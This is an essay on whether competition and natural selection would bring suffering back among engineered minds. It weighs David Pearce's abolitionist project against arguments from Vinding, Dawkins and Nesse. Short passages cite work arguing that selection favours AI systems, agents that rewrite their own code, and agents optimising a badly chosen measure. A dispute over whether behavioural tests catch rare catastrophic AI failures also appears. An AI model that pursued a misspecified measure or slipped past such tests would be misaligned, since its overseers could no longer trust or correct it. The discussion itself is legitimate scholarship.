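# Would Darwinian competition bring suffering back among future agents?

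## What suffering, selection and engineered happiness mean here

The abolitionist project is the proposal that humans should use biotechnology to end suffering in every creature that can feel. Its best-known defender is the philosopher David Pearce, and most of the argument about it concerns whether anyone could do it and whether anyone should. A further question is whether competition would bring suffering back if the project succeeded. Suppose designers have produced a population of minds that never feel bad but still have reasons to act, because some things feel wonderful to them and others merely pleasant. Then a rare variant appears that can suffer, and it works slightly faster or copies itself slightly more often than its neighbours.

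If a capacity to suffer makes the variant better at something, then on the simplest reading of evolutionary theory its share grows with every generation until the old type has almost gone, and suffering returns without anybody having wanted it. People disagree about whether a capacity to suffer would be an advantage. Some think a happier variant would do better, or one that feels nothing at all. Understanding the disagreement requires a few definitions from the psychology of feeling and the theory of natural selection.

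### The abolitionist project

*The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) is part manifesto and part forecast. Pearce expects genetic engineering and nanotechnology to remove the biological basis of suffering over roughly the next thousand years, and he predicts that the last unpleasant experience in the world "will be a precisely dateable event". He would replace suffering with a motivation system he calls gradients of bliss, in which differences between good and better feelings guide behaviour and the agent never feels bad. He also discusses undirected ecstasy, like that of a laboratory rat that presses a lever all day to stimulate its own pleasure centres, but treats it as one option among many. He explains present suffering in Darwinian terms, arguing that pain and low mood exist because they served our ancestors' genes. If selection produced suffering once, this raises the question of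 whether it would do so again among future agents.

### What counts as suffering

Hedonic tone is how good or bad an experience feels, on a scale from negative through neutral to positive. Psychologists use a similar concept, "core affect", which *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* describes as a raw feeling that is always present in the background, whether or not it is about anything. Suffering is any experience with negative hedonic tone. This broad definition includes both a burn and a boring afternoon, if the boredom feels bad.

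A hedonic set-point is easy to confuse with a hedonic floor. A person's set-point is the partly heritable average level of mood to which they tend to return after good or bad events. A hedonic floor is an engineered minimum below which an agent's hedonic tone cannot fall. Raising the set-point does not create a floor, since a very cheerful person with a kidney stone is still in agony. BLTC's *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), a talk about the prospect of parents choosing their children's genes, concedes that turning down everyone's sensitivity to physical pain would make suffering rarer and milder without abolishing it.

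Set-points can be measured, though they are less fixed than the name suggests. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. For wellbeing, *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* reports average heritabilities of 40% and 36% from two meta-analyses, the first covering more than 30,000 twins. *Swedish Well-Being* puts the figure at 60–70% for the part of wellbeing that stays stable over a lifetime. But *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites lasting shifts after unemployment and marriage. Most people's set-points lie above neutral, the same paper notes, but nobody has a floor in the engineered sense.

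Detecting damage is different from suffering. Nociception is the detection and signalling of harmful stimuli by specialised sensory neurons. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, and adds that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to establish that someone is in pain. A robot could withdraw its arm from a flame without feeling anything unpleasant, and BLTC uses such robots to argue that the function of pain can be separated from the feeling. So if competition restored or preserved only damage detection, suffering would not have returned.

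Wanting and liking can also occur separately. The evidence comes largely from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two of the brain's reward regions. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they showed the normal signs of liking it, such as licking their lips. People can want something without liking it, too. In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for saline and one for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, but pressed the cocaine button more often.

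*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes a case in which animals wanted something before they had ever experienced liking it. Rats learned that a metal lever signaled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they shrank from the lever. Experimenters then used drugs to induce a salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked it, although they had not yet tasted salt in this new state and found it pleasant.

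A rat's lip-licking is only indirect evidence about hedonic tone. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the brain process that shows up in behaviour, because he thinks this process can occur without conscious feeling. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux doubts that science can settle whether animals feel anything at all. The cocaine result, that an agent can work for something without enjoying it or knowing that it wants it, is harder to dismiss because the users could report what they felt.

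### What selection requires

People usually meet natural selection as a fact about plants and animals, but the logic is more general. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that do so too.
- Differential multiplication: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.

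Fitness here means how fast a type of agent multiplies relative to its rivals, whether by birth, copying, purchase or deployment.

None of the conditions for selection involves genes. Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist, noted that cultural inheritance would work as well as biological inheritance. He also denied that selection requires scarcity, since if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still come to predominate. He described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues got RNA molecules to evolve in a test tube without cells. With a chemical present that interferes with copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary molecule every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant's advantage depended entirely on its surroundings, which is a reason to be suspicious when anyone calls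 pain or joy "fitter" without specifying the environment.

How much does "slightly better" matter? If a variant multiplies $1+s$ times as fast as the common type in each generation, then the ratio of the one to the other after $t$ generations is

$$R_t = R_0\,(1+s)^t.$$

A variant that starts as one in a million and has a 1% advantage reaches half the population after about 1,390 generations. For humans, at 25 years to a generation, that is some 35,000 years, during which many things could interrupt the process. Software that copies itself once a day would get there in under four years. With a 10% advantage, the variant needs only about 145 generations.

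The formula holds the advantage constant, but real cases are often more complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples in which populations meet Lewontin's conditions but don't evolve, or evolve without meeting them. Sometimes a type does well only while it is rare, so it spreads to a certain share of the population and stops. The population in the opening example could therefore end up with a mix of both types.

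### Children, emulations and products

Designed children are the most familiar case. Parents who choose genomes will choose differently, which supplies the variation, and their children can pass the edited genomes on. A design spreads if the people who carry it have more children than average, or if more parents choose it. BLTC calls the second route "unnatural" selection and expects it to be intense. The two routes could favour different temperaments, since the temperament most parents would choose for a child may not be the one that leads people to have the most children.

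An emulation, also called an upload or "em", is a working software copy of a particular human brain, and is so far hypothetical. Emulations of different people would differ as the people do, and editing could make them differ more. A copy would resemble its original in character far more closely than a child resembles a parent. How many copies were made of each emulation would depend on whether someone thought it worth copying and could afford to run the copies. Much of the worry about emulations concerns a Malthusian economy, in which population grows until average income only just covers the cost of running an agent. Lewontin's bacteria show that selection does not need such conditions, but small differences in cost or output would matter more under them, because a slightly less productive worker could no longer pay for its hardware.

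The third case already exists in part. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Lewontin's conditions to AI systems. The systems vary because companies and users adapt them to different jobs. Each generation resembles the last because developers reuse code, training data and designs that worked, and Hendrycks points out that the copying need not be exact. Buyers adopt some products and drop others. In his example, Chrome spread while Internet Explorer dwindled, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. A kind of selection also happens before a product is released. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system towards a set objective, as the most conspicuous selection pressure on today's most powerful systems.

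The three conditions can hold whether or not an AI system feels anything. What a system says about its feelings is weak evidence that it has them. Berridge warned in 2018 that a program might soon speak convincingly about enjoying a sunset without feeling anything.

### Selection without accidents

The variant in the opening example need not be a random mutant. Random mutation is only one source of variation, and a slow one. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mechanisms in a mathematical model of a population whose environment has changed. In the Darwinian version, behaviour is fixed at birth, and the population adapts only as individuals whose behaviour already suits the new environment multiply. This can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at the start. In the Lamarckian version, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In the "agent-directed"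 version, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest.

Existing systems do some of this. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, evaluate the results and keep the successful changes. In the same way, a designer, or an agent redesigning itself, could deliberately try out a capacity for bad feeling to see whether performance improved. The capacity could also emerge unnoticed, because a test that scored only finished work would not detect a fall in hedonic tone. In Lo and Zhao's model, agents that search against a badly chosen measure converge on the wrong behaviour, and they do so sooner when they search harder.

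Deliberate choice might equally keep such variants out, as breeders have kept dogs manageable. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that selection does not by itself make AI systems selfish or dangerous. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he says the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and he contrasts domestication with "going feral". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" settings, but they trust the breeder less because tests of a complex system's behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Their dispute is about danger to humans rather than how the systems feel, but it is also relevant to suffering, because someone would have to preserve a hedonic floor while selecting for other traits.

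### Four predictions

Lewontin's conditions determine when a population will change, but not what it will change into. There are four main predictions about the feelings of future agents.

- Happy minds. Agents with high hedonic tone outcompete the rest, so the variant that can suffer dies out and the floor hardly needs defending. Pearce expects something close to this.
- Pain-driven minds. Bad feeling does some job that a drop from wonderful to pleasant cannot do, or does it more cheaply, and agents that have it displace agents that lack it.
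- Minds that want to live whether or not they enjoy it. Selection acts on wanting, on the readiness to work, carry on and make copies, and has no direct grip on liking. Hedonic tone could then settle on either side of neutral.
- Minds that feel nothing. Experience of any kind turns out to be a cost that leaner competitors avoid, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored. Suffering stays abolished, and happiness goes with it.

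## The case that selection would favour happy minds

David Pearce expects selection to turn against misery once people choose their children's genes. He made the case in *The Reproductive Revolution*, a 2008 talk on BLTC's site, and defends it in replies to objections on his website, HedWeb. He argues that adaptive behaviour does not require anyone to feel bad. If he is right, a happy population could hold its own against rivals that suffer. Pearce also thinks parents will choose happier genes, whether they are tender-hearted or merely ambitious, and he needs this claim to explain why such a population would arise and spread.

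### Steering by differences

An animal has to register when its situation gets worse and respond, and Pearce thinks that is all it has to do. In the BLTC talk he argues that a creature could steer by the contrast between "wonderful" and "not-quite-as-wonderful", because behaviour depends on the difference between the two feelings, not on where they sit on the scale. He points to some people with chronic pain, who are guided by changes in how much pain they feel. If a range wholly below neutral can guide someone, he sees no reason why a range wholly above it could not.

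In posts on HedWeb (2026), he has since compared gradients of bliss to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is enjoyable throughout. He also illustrates the idea with invented numbers in HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025). If human feeling now runs from −10 to +10, our descendants' might run from +70 to +100. Their range would be wider than ours, so they would still feel plenty of contrast, but even their lowest point would be better than anything people feel today.

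Happiness still has to vary, because a creature that feels equally good whatever happens has no reason to eat or look after its young. Pearce says on HedWeb that uniformly happy beings "will be out-reproduced", so gradients of bliss are partly a concession to selection. He calls them a practical stopgap and allows that the dips might also disappear once machines do all the maintenance and people have stopped dying.

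Pearce disputes the common suspicion that contented creatures would be idle. He says the happiest people tend to be the most motivated and depressed people the least, though he grants that opiates produce a lazy sort of bliss. In a forum discussion with Pfhorrest and Olivier5, he mentions his chess program, which always beats him. He badly wants to win each time, but losing doesn't make him suffer unless his mood is already dark.

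But Pearce also admits, on HedWeb, that the link between high mood and high motivation may be an accident of evolutionary history. The brain's systems for wanting and liking evolved together, and he thinks engineers could in principle separate them. Berridge's experiments suggest he is right, since his rats licked their lips at sugar but would never seek it out. If so, the energy of cheerful people is much weaker evidence about designed minds than about brains built roughly like ours.

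### Does selection care how pain feels?

HedWeb's *Objections. No 26* responds to the claim that selection pressure will always exist. Pearce agrees that it will, for as long as people age and die. But he says the way suffering feels "isn't adaptive per se", and concludes that the genes responsible for it will disappear.

If selection responds only to behaviour and not to how the behaviour feels, it gives happy minds no advantage over suffering ones. Imagine one population whose feelings run from +70 to +100 and another whose feelings run from −20 to +10, with the same differences in feeling between outcomes and the same behaviour. They would multiply at the same rate, so neither would outcompete the other. A mutation that lowered its carriers' mood by 90 points could even spread through the happy population by chance, because selection wouldn't act against it. The premise therefore shows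 only that happy minds would be at no disadvantage, and Pearce needs another reason to expect selection to favour them.

Pearce isn't certain of the claim either. On HedWeb he says that unpleasantness might be indispensable for some acts of judgement or self-examination, in which case abolitionism would have a narrower appeal. Some of his later remarks add to the difficulty. In a 2025 interview, he argued that experience must have effects of its own, since otherwise people could not talk about it. In the 2026 posts on HedWeb he writes that the pain-pleasure axis has a "built-in proto-functionality". Creatures shun pain and embrace pleasure, he says, and no alien biosphere could have the two reversed. If pain repels by nature, then the way it feels may have a function after all. Pearce can reply that a dip from bliss repels too. Whether it repels as strongly, and whether an agent can learn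 as much from it, is partly a mathematical question, and he doesn't try to answer it.

Physical pain is his hardest case, because damaged tissue will be as dangerous in a thousand years as it is now. The BLTC talk offers two ways out, and Pearce says that people could combine them:

- The "Cyborg Solution" hands the job to devices. Implants or tiny robots would detect damage and respond to it, and the person would feel nothing unpleasant. Since feelings would no longer have to carry the warning, this route permits maximum bliss all the time.
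- "Radical Recalibration" keeps feeling as the signal but moves the whole scale upward. A hand on a hot stove would feel distinctly less wonderful than a hand anywhere else.

An implant is an extra thing to build, power and trust, so a competitor that managed without one might have an edge. And if a device both detects a burn and moves the hand, neither pleasure nor pain has a role in the process. Pearce notes on HedWeb that signalling needs neither experience nor an organic body. He finds this encouraging because it suggests that pain is dispensable, but the same reasoning would make bliss dispensable too.

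### What parents would choose

Pearce expects the push towards happiness to come from parents. In the BLTC talk, he asks his audience to imagine choosing a future child's temperament on a ten-point scale. He had asked people this in a few straw polls, which he calls unscientific, and he estimates that most would choose an 8 or a 9, while a surprising number say 10. Happy children are also more fun to raise. He thinks billions of private decisions like this would raise the average set-point without any government programme. He also thinks standards would rise with it, so that people would come to see what their parents' generation considered an enhancement as remedial treatment.

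This could be a powerful force. For designed children, the factor $1+s$ by which one type gains on another each generation is the product of two numbers:

$$1+s = c \times r.$$

Here $c$ is the factor by which parents' choices shift the odds towards the happier design, and $r$ is the number of children its carriers have relative to everyone else. Suppose parental choice raises the odds by half in each generation, so $c = 1.5$. The happier design then spreads as long as its carriers have more than two-thirds as many children as other people. A temperament could therefore take over even if its carriers had fewer children, provided enough parents chose it.

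How large $c$ could be depends on how well parents can control mood through genes. Pearce's example in 2008 was a gene involved in transporting serotonin. He said that after three or more bad events in five years, people with two short copies had an 80% chance of becoming clinically depressed, against 30% for people with the long version. He also said that no single gene causes depression, and this one now looks like a poor way to control mood. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, an AI-assisted essay, cites evidence that the short version has opposite effects in different cultures. It also points out that Pearce's case awkwardly requires set-points that gene editing can move but social reform can't shift for long. If genes affect mood less than he assumes, the rise would be slower but could still happen.

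A more serious limit is that parents who choose an 8 only raise a set-point, which does not create the floor Pearce wants. In HedWeb's *Objections. No 30*, he also predicts that the first enhanced children will have gradients of modest wellbeing, because few parents would choose sublime wellbeing at first.

*No 30* is mainly about "pushy" parents, who would rather have a successful child than a happy one. Pearce thinks they would choose high set-points anyway. On his account, low mood evolved because a low-ranking member of a group did better to submit and keep quiet than to fight on, while cheerfulness goes with dominance and reproductive success. He therefore expects ambitious parents to avoid the genes for depression, even if they care no more about a child's mood than about its eye colour. He adds that "lovability" should become highly adaptive for both children and pets.

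This argument is persuasive about depression but less so about other suffering, since a parent who wants a winner may well want a child who hates to lose. Pearce himself gives two reasons to worry. He says in the BLTC talk that many high achievers in art, science and politics have had at least a mild form of bipolar disorder, which can cause terrible suffering, and in *No 30* he exempts bipolarity from his claim that low spirits are no use to a potential winner. He also discusses positional goods in the talk, which are advantages worth having only if other people lack them. If every parent picks genes for height, nobody gains and everyone ends up with health problems. Pearce puts happiness in a different category because it benefits a child however happy the neighbours are. But if dread or dissatisfaction helped a child beat its classmates, it would be a positional good, and parents could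 compete to select for it as they would for height.

This argument assumes that the chooser wants the child to do well, or at least enjoys its company. Humans have deliberately bred other animals for many generations. Pets have done fairly well out of it, but pigs and chickens were bred for meat and eggs, and Pearce regards factory farming as one of the great horrors of the present. Foresight favours happiness only if the chooser benefits from it or cares about it. An employer or a state that ordered workers by design would be in the farmer's position, and whether it chose happy workers would depend on whether they were more productive.

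### "Not evolutionarily stable"

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade. One objection on HedWeb (number 27 on the site, 28 in the PDF) is that paradise-engineering fails this test because invincibly happy creatures would be more vulnerable than anxious, discontented ones, so selfish mutants would invade and replace them.

Pearce replies that the objection conflates whether our descendants could be stably happy with whether they could be stably unselfish. He says the stability of happiness depends on its kind. Wireheading, or direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, is not stable while people still age and die, because wireheads have no inclination to breed or raise children. Gradients of wellbeing can be stable, because they motivate and protect the creatures that have them. He says fitness depends on how creatures behave and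 reproduce, and does not require experience to feel any particular way.

He is more tentative about unselfishness, and says that abolitionism doesn't depend on it. A gene can be "selfish" in the technical sense, spreading at the expense of its alternatives, while making its carrier kind. If parents preferred a gene variant that made children more loving, their preference would make it spread, and mean-spirited mutants could not displace it.

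He then grants his critics, for the sake of argument, that people will stay selfish and that invincible happiness makes them vulnerable. But the more vulnerable people are, he argues, the more they gain from making sure that everyone else is happy and well-disposed too. Self-interest would lead them to edit the genes for psychopathy out of the population, and only sustained malevolence would keep the old cruelties going.

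But this gives each person a reason to want other people's children to be happy and harmless, and no reason to make their own children so. If discontent confers an advantage, a selfish parent does best by having the one discontented child in a contented world, and every other selfish parent has the same incentive. Arms control has the same problem, and it needs inspectors. Pearce partly acknowledges this when he says that reproductive decisions will be collective, and that kinds of selection between groups that could not work in nature would then become workable. The argument then relies on an authority to control reproduction rather than on happy minds being fitter.

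Pearce ends his reply by claiming that "Misery is not a stable strategy", because rational agents try to escape it and will soon have the collective means to do so. This uses "stable" in a different sense from evolutionary game theory. Hunger persists in animals because trying to escape it keeps them alive. Similarly, a type of agent can spread even if every member wants to feel better. Pearce's argument requires that agents can remove their misery without being outcompeted by agents that keep theirs, which is the point in dispute. To his credit, he calls the whole reply "scenario-spinning, not true game-theoretic modelling" and says that the nature of the winning strategy is an open question.

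Pearce's recent remarks put more weight on protecting a world without suffering once it exists. In the 2025 interview, he proposed multiple genetic safeguards so that pain could never return. In 2026, on HedWeb, he imagined a successor to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, watching over everyone's suffering-resistant genome. These safeguards may be ordinary prudence, but there would be much less need for them if miserable minds were certain to be outcompeted.

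### People who don't edit, and people who cheat

Parental choice can only favour happy minds if parents use it. HedWeb's *Objections. No 31* considers those who might not, such as religious families, people who distrust the technology and careless teenagers. Pearce concedes that the objection's key premise is probably correct, and that some suffering will persist as long as anyone reproduces in the old way.

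The problem is worse if people who decline editing also have larger families, because their share of the population can then grow rather than merely persist. Suppose, with invented figures, that couples who edit have 1.5 children on average, couples who refuse have 2.5, and children follow their parents' example. The ratio of refusers to editors then grows by two-thirds each generation. Starting from 1% of the population, refusers would make up half of it after about nine generations, or 225 years.

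Pearce uses this reasoning against antinatalists, who hold that it is wrong to have children. Some of them hope to end suffering by persuading everyone to stop. In the forum discussion with Pfhorrest and colleagues, Pearce calls the argument from selection pressure "fatal" to that hope, since people disposed to be antinatalists would leave no descendants, and he links to an article on how religious people have more children than secular ones. The argument is weaker against genome editing, because people who edit their children's genomes do reproduce. But selection would still work against editing wherever those people have fewer children than others.

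Pearce's answer depends on ending ageing. Once medicine can keep people young indefinitely, he says, hardly anyone will refuse it, and the planet will fill up. *No 26* puts the Earth's limit at 50 to 100 billion people. Births would then have to become rare, and society would have to control them. When superhappy, superintelligent adults did create a new person, they would be most unlikely to choose the old genes for misery. In *No 31* he deliberately doesn't describe how the controls would work, and he admits that controlling births doesn't prove that anyone would use the controls to make people happy. He trusts that the controllers would answer to democratic institutions, but if refusers had become the majority over the preceding two centuries, they could outvote everyone else.

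Control also gives a large reproductive advantage to anyone who breaks the rules. In the BLTC talk, Pearce says that if most people responsibly put off having children, any predisposition to "cheat" and have them "might be highly (genetically) adaptive", at least in the short run. If nobody else reproduces, a lineage that doubles every hundred years goes from one in a billion to half the population in about 3,000 years, which is not long for people who expect to live for millennia. The urge to reproduce spreads in this case whether the cheats are blissful or wretched. Pearce says in the same talk that plausible stories about selection between groups are hard to construct even for the far future, a gloomier view than he takes in his reply on stability. He concludes that the state will have to intrude increasingly into reproduction.

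Even perfect control of births would not quite end selection. Lewontin's condition covers survival as well as reproduction, and Pearce's immortals can still die in accidents. If some temperaments make them more careful, those temperaments will very slowly become more common as less careful immortals die.

In the 2025 interview, Pearce was less hopeful about the private choices he began with. He said the reproductive revolution had "stalled" since the scandal over He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who produced gene-edited babies. He expected Darwinian genomes to "persist and proliferate indefinitely" unless all parents everywhere edit their children's genes, and suffering to last at least several more centuries. In 2026 he wondered on HedWeb whether AI could help end suffering within decades, but he thought the political obstacles made that utopian.

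Pearce does have one new tool, the gene drive. This is a piece of engineered DNA that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread a trait even when the trait lowers fitness. He would use drives mainly to reduce suffering in wild animals. With drives, his case depends less on happiness being adaptive, but if a drive significantly lowers fitness, any mutant that can block it has an advantage.

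### If digital minds can feel

Pearce's argument in the 2008 talk assumes that our descendants will keep organic brains, perhaps with implants, and that nobody will "upload". His main reason is what he calls phenomenal binding, the joining of many pieces of experience into a single mind. He thinks binding depends on quantum effects in nervous systems that no ordinary digital computer can reproduce, so even a perfect emulation of a brain would have no unified experience. He acknowledges that this is very much a minority view and has proposed a physical experiment that could refute it.

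Pearce has not changed his mind, but he has become more explicit about the consequences of being wrong. In the 2025 interview, he said that if digital computers can support unified minds, the abolitionist project as he conceives it "would be transformed". In HedWeb posts that year, he wrote that people who disbelieve in digital suffering need to make sure they are not making a catastrophic moral error.

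If he is wrong about binding, the claim that agents can steer by differences carries over to emulations, because it doesn't depend on what a brain is made of. The point about depression also carries over, because a listless emulation would be a poor worker. The argument about tender-hearted parents mostly does not, because customers and owners would decide which emulations to copy, and they need not enjoy an emulation's company or care how it feels. An emulation that controlled its own copying might choose more kindly, because the copies would be so much like itself.

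The argument from a full planet changes most. Pearce says in HedWeb's *No 31* that physical limits would hold even for uploads, and he infers that society would have to control reproduction to avoid a Malthusian catastrophe. But those limits would stop growth even if nobody decided to stop it. Copying could continue until it produced a Malthusian economy.

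## The case that competition would favour pain

Pearce thinks people can undo what evolution did to their moods. The philosopher Magnus Vinding sees some reason in the same evolutionary history to expect suffering to persist. He makes this argument in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, which is mostly about morality. The objection is that people give suffering extra moral weight because evolution happened to make human pains stronger than human pleasures, and that future minds need not share this imbalance. Vinding replies, in part, that they may well share it.

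Vinding says that overridingly intense suffering seems to have been adaptive for animals. He thinks the future is fairly likely to be highly competitive. If it is, and if competition still favours agents whose suffering is stronger than their pleasure, future beings will probably have such suffering too, however advanced their technology. Beings built for maximal motivation might even have "maximal intensities of suffering". He says that the feelings that drive sentient beings today are some evidence about the feelings that will drive later ones, but he doesn't present this as a forecast and notes that nothing guarantees the future will resemble the past.

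The evidence would be stronger if many lineages had evolved pain separately, since that suggests pain is useful. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Evolution of Pain*, thinks this must have happened, but he also says that jellyfish, insects and worms do quite well without pain. Some researchers think that certain insects do feel something like it, but if McGinn is right about insects, competition alone isn't enough to produce pain. Also, every animal that feels pain got it from natural selection working on nerve cells, which is a narrow basis for predictions about designed minds. Vinding's argument therefore needs an account of what pain does for a competitor that nothing else could do.

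### Losses and gains

An animal that misses a chance to mate can usually try again, but one that dies loses all its remaining chances. Suppose an animal can expect ten more matings, each producing half a surviving offspring on average. One mating gains it 0.5 offspring, while a fatal mistake loses it 5. If the strength of a feeling is roughly proportional to the number of offspring at stake, the animal's fear of predators should be about ten times as strong as its desire for a mate.

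Vinding quotes a version of this argument from the researcher Carl Shulman, who suggested that, for this reason, orgasm may be less intense than the pain of a deadly injury. But Shulman was asking whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient, and he saw no obstacle to pleasures far more intense than any humans have now.

Vinding also argues that, from moment to moment, avoiding the worst outcome mattered more to our ancestors than securing the best one, though he grants that there are counterarguments about how much more. He considers the objection that a few individuals, such as very powerful men, had enormous numbers of children, so the gap between an average life and a very successful one was wider than the gap between an average life and death. He replies that such success takes continual effort, while death happens once and those with the most offspring still to come lose the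 most by it.

He has more doubt about whether animals pursue gains for the sake of pleasure at all. On a rival model, cravings and needs drive animals both to flee danger and to seek mates, and success brings relief instead of a positive good. This would be worse for Pearce, because discomfort would drive even the pursuit of good things. But the cocaine users who pressed a button they called worthless were working for a drug without any craving they could report, so at least some wanting seems not to bother the person who has it.

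The asymmetry also depends on death being final and on single successes being small, which need not be true for emulations. An emulation backed up this morning would lose only a few hours of memories if its hardware failed, while one that impressed an employer might be copied a million times. By the same reasoning, its strongest feelings would then be responses to opportunities. Losses would still matter more than gains wherever a whole line of copies could go bankrupt together.

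Even where it holds, the asymmetry between threats and opportunities concerns only how strong a signal should be. If an agent's feelings were always above neutral, a drop of thirty points could still signal a lion, and a rise of three points could signal a mate. Someone who expects suffering to return has to explain why the stronger signal should feel bad.

### Why not a red flag?

In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), the biologist Richard Dawkins asks why an animal that picks up a red-hot cinder should suffer an agony that can last for days. Its brain could in theory, he writes, raise "a little red flag" without any pain, or rewire itself so that the animal never picks one up again.

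Dawkins offers a possible answer but says he has no decisive one. One impulse in a brain can override another, as a desire to be slim can override hunger. He thinks an animal would override a painless warning flag more readily than real pain, and animals that override their warnings tend to die. People under torture sometimes withstand real pain to protect their comrades or their cause, and Dawkins expects they would hold out more often if they had only a flag. He says mutants with flags instead of pain might well do worse than their rivals in the wild.

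Dawkins returned to the idea in 2026, in an UnHerd article that the biologist Jerry Coyne quotes in *Dawkins* (2026), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. A day of conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had led him to ask why natural selection didn't just produce competent creatures that lack consciousness. He again suggested that pain must be "unimpeachably painful", since otherwise an animal might ignore lethal bee stings in pursuit of honey. But he also suggested that there may be a conscious and an unconscious way of being competent, and that life on Earth may have taken the conscious one. In that case the prevalence of pain on Earth would be an accident of history. Coyne objects that this gives consciousness no selective advantage, which is true, but a trait doesn't need an advantage over an alternative that never arose.

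The claim that animals must not overrule pain also doesn't fully fit the biology. Nesse and Schulkin (2019) point out in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* that the body's own opioids dull pain in severe danger, when an animal has to act despite its injuries. A zebra with a torn leg does better to run from a lion than to lie still. Natural selection seems to have made pain a strong deterrent that an animal can still override when the alternative is worse. The honey example also fits this pattern, because a bear that puts up with a few harmless stings for a large meal gains more than it loses.

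Dawkins's second argument doesn't depend on the first. Even if red flags worked, he says, natural selection would not favour them merely because they are less unpleasant. He imagines a gene that tranquillises gazelles when a predator is about to kill them. It would prevent a huge amount of suffering, but it would not spread, because a gazelle that dies calmly leaves no more offspring than one that dies terrified. In *Was Evolution Worth It?*, the philosopher Guy Kahane adds that a mechanism for switching off only the useless pain would burden animals so much that selection would act against it.

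These points explain how a world can contain far more suffering than its inhabitants need. They also weaken Vinding's inference from the past, because if pain would have persisted even where a flag worked equally well, its persistence is not evidence that flags work worse.

### Alarms that are usually false

Dawkins was asking why a warning should hurt so much. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, explains why warnings should go off so often. His example is an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. Running away costs it energy whether or not the noise came from a lion. Staying costs it nothing if there is no lion and a great deal if there is. Call the cost of running $C_D$, the harm that running would prevent $C_H$, and the probability of a lion $p$. If running gives complete protection, the impala should run whenever

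$$C_D < p\,C_H, \qquad \text{that is, whenever} \qquad p > \frac{C_D}{C_H}.$$

Nesse supposes that an impala burns 300 kilocalories when it flees, and that a lion's attack does harm equivalent to losing 300,000. The impala should then run from any noise that has more than one chance in a thousand of being a lion. Of every thousand times it flees from noises at that threshold, 999 will be false alarms, even though its nervous system is working perfectly. He calls this the smoke-detector principle, because householders put up with many false alarms to avoid missing one fire. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he recalls that he could not at first believe his calculations.

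Nesse and Schulkin apply the principle to pain, arguing that too much pain harms fitness less than too little, so disorders of excessive pain are far more common. In the United States, 10% of people report chronic severe back pain. Repeated injury can also lower the threshold at which something hurts. This protects damaged tissue while it heals, but each new pain can lower the threshold further until the pain becomes chronic.

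The principle extends beyond bodily pain. Nesse and Schulkin describe anxiety, jealousy and boredom as unpleasant states that push people out of harmful situations, and Marks and Nesse suggest in *Fear and Fitness* (1994) that too little anxiety may itself be a disorder. A happy population without any of these states would need other ways to get its members out of harmful situations.

But the principle doesn't imply that an alarm has to hurt. Johnson (2013) describes a bias towards the less harmful error as a general principle of engineering and gives the example of real smoke alarms, which feel nothing. If effective alarms do hurt, however, this bias means that competition would produce a great deal of pain that corresponds to no actual harm.

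Competition would also put designers who cared about their agents' suffering at a disadvantage. Suppose a designer considered an agent's fear as bad in itself as losing 2,700 kilocalories. With Nesse's figures, this designer would have the agent run only when the chance of a lion exceeded 1%. If the chance was 0.5%, the agent would stay put and lose an average of 1,500 kilocalories, while a rival whose designer gave fear no weight would run, using 300. The kinder design would be 1,200 kilocalories worse off on average each time.

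Designers have other ways to reduce false alarms, though. Sharper senses would let an agent tell lions from mice more often. Making damage easier to repair would also help. If repairing the agent took only 3,000 kilocalories, it should ignore any danger with a probability below 10%. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, says that blocking unnecessary defences already relieves a great deal of human suffering, but that it is worthwhile only when people can predict which defences are unnecessary. Engineers who could inspect an agent's internal states might predict this better than doctors do.

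### What a designer could do instead

Natural selection can only modify existing animals and cannot look ahead, whereas a designer can plan and start from nothing. If an agent might ignore a red flag, the designer can take the decision away from the agent. Some factory presses have a light beam across the opening, and the press stops when a hand breaks the beam, however far behind schedule the operator is. The human body has similar automatic responses. Contestabile (2007), in *The Biological Evolution of Pain*, notes that people with a completely severed spinal cord still have reflex responses to harmful stimuli below the injury, although no pain signal from there can reach the brain.

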